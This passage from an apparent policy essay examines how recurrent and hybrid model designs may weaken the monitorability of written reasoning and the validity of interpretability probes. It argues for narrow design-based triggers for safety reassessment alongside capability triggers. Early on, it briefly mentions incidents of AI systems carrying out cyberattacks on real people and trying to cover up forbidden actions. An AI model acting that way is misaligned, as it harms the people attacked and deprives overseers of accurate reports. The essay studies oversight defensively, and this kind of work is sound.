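This is partly because reading a model's output is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also has incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was processing when it acted, which its written reasoning may not show.

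Google DeepMind made a similar move earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

The new priorities could make interpretability easier to apply to hybrids. A complete account of a hybrid would have to explain every update to its recurrent state. A monitor on the residual stream can be useful without that account, and probes of this kind already work on several recurrent models. However, a team looking for results within 18 months has less reason to study the recurrent state itself. If a failure began there, a monitor might detect the bad behaviour without revealing its cause.

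### Readable reasoning as a design choice

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that a model's written reasoning gives overseers a valuable but fragile view of its intentions. They asked developers to measure how well monitors can use this reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. They also warned about new architectures that reason in internal numbers and may not need to write anything down.

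Developers now measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Anthropic's own result for Mythos 5.2. Acting on such findings is harder. OpenAI released Astra in September, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that it was more capable and harder to monitor. OpenAI may have weighed the loss and judged it acceptable, but neither company has publicly named a level of monitorability below which it would reject a model or an architecture.

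AISI gives the strongest official support for considering readability at the design stage. For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties likely to erode without intervention. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Taylor lists changes to memory and learning among the threats and recommends that developers "preserve text-based reasoning and memory architectures where possible".

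Ordinary hybrids don't clearly go against that advice. Taylor and colleagues worry about the memory an AI system keeps or sends to other systems, which today is mostly text that people can read. A recurrent state normally lasts for one conversation, and a KV cache is no easier to read. A hybrid would raise their concern if a company saved its recurrent state at the end of one session and loaded it into the next in place of written notes. This is tempting because the state stays the same size however much the model has processed. A developer could prohibit the practice by policy and still use recurrent layers.

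The experts also disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model that lost readable reasoning could still be fairly monitorable under this definition if its actions revealed what it was doing or probes worked well.

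### The case for capability triggers

Capability triggers catch a dangerous model regardless of what made it dangerous. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber abilities improved, probably through extra training, while its recurrent layers stayed the same. A trigger tied to changes in recurrent layers would have missed the improvement. A broader architectural trigger might have fired because the remaining attention layers became sparse, but it would have pointed evaluators to the wrong cause.

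Architecture is also hard to define in regulation. Developers change the number of attention heads, the position encodings or the mix of experts in nearly every generation, and most of these changes have no known effect on safety. A long list of designs that require reassessment would soon be out of date, while a short one would encourage companies to label new kinds of layers as familiar ones to avoid reassessment.

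Requiring more assessments can make each one less thorough. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened its interval for post-training improvements from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent evaluations over thorough ones. A rule requiring reassessment after every small design change could have the same effect.

### The case for adding a design trigger

A capability trigger tests whether a model has become more dangerous, not whether the evidence for its safety still applies. A developer might rely on a probe validated on a Transformer, a monitor that reads written reasoning, and several years of experience with similar models. Changing the types of layers in the model could make all three less reliable without changing any capability score.

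Taylor and colleagues want developers to specify which properties their safety claims depend on, and to forecast whether those properties will last, "so that safety arguments do not silently expire". This is a better basis for deciding when to recheck safety evidence than a list of layer types. The developer would have to recheck only the evidence that a new design could plausibly invalidate.

Testing monitorability only when a model's design changes would not be enough, since nobody has tied the decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability to a design change. Every major release needs the test, even if its layers have not changed.

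The two kinds of trigger can work together if the design trigger is narrow. It could apply to changes in how a model carries information between tokens, between sessions or from one reasoning step to the next. A developer that made such a change would repeat the checks most likely to be affected:

- whether probes and monitors from the previous model still detect what they should
- whether the new model still follows an early rule at the end of a long and hostile text
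- how much reasoning the new design allows between written tokens, which a published calculator can estimate
- which claims in the safety case rest on experience with the old design

Most of this takes far less effort than a full assessment of catastrophic risk, and a company that found no difference could stop there. Kimi K3 would have qualified because of both its recurrent layers and its Attention Residuals, while a larger Qwen3.5 with the same pattern of layers would not have qualified.

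Enforcement would be easiest in the EU, where companies already tell the AI Office how each systemic-risk model differs from their earlier ones. The office could ask for these checks whenever a company reports a new kind of layer. For closed models elsewhere, outsiders would have to trust the developer to say that the design had changed, unless reviewers gained the right to disclose at least that fact.
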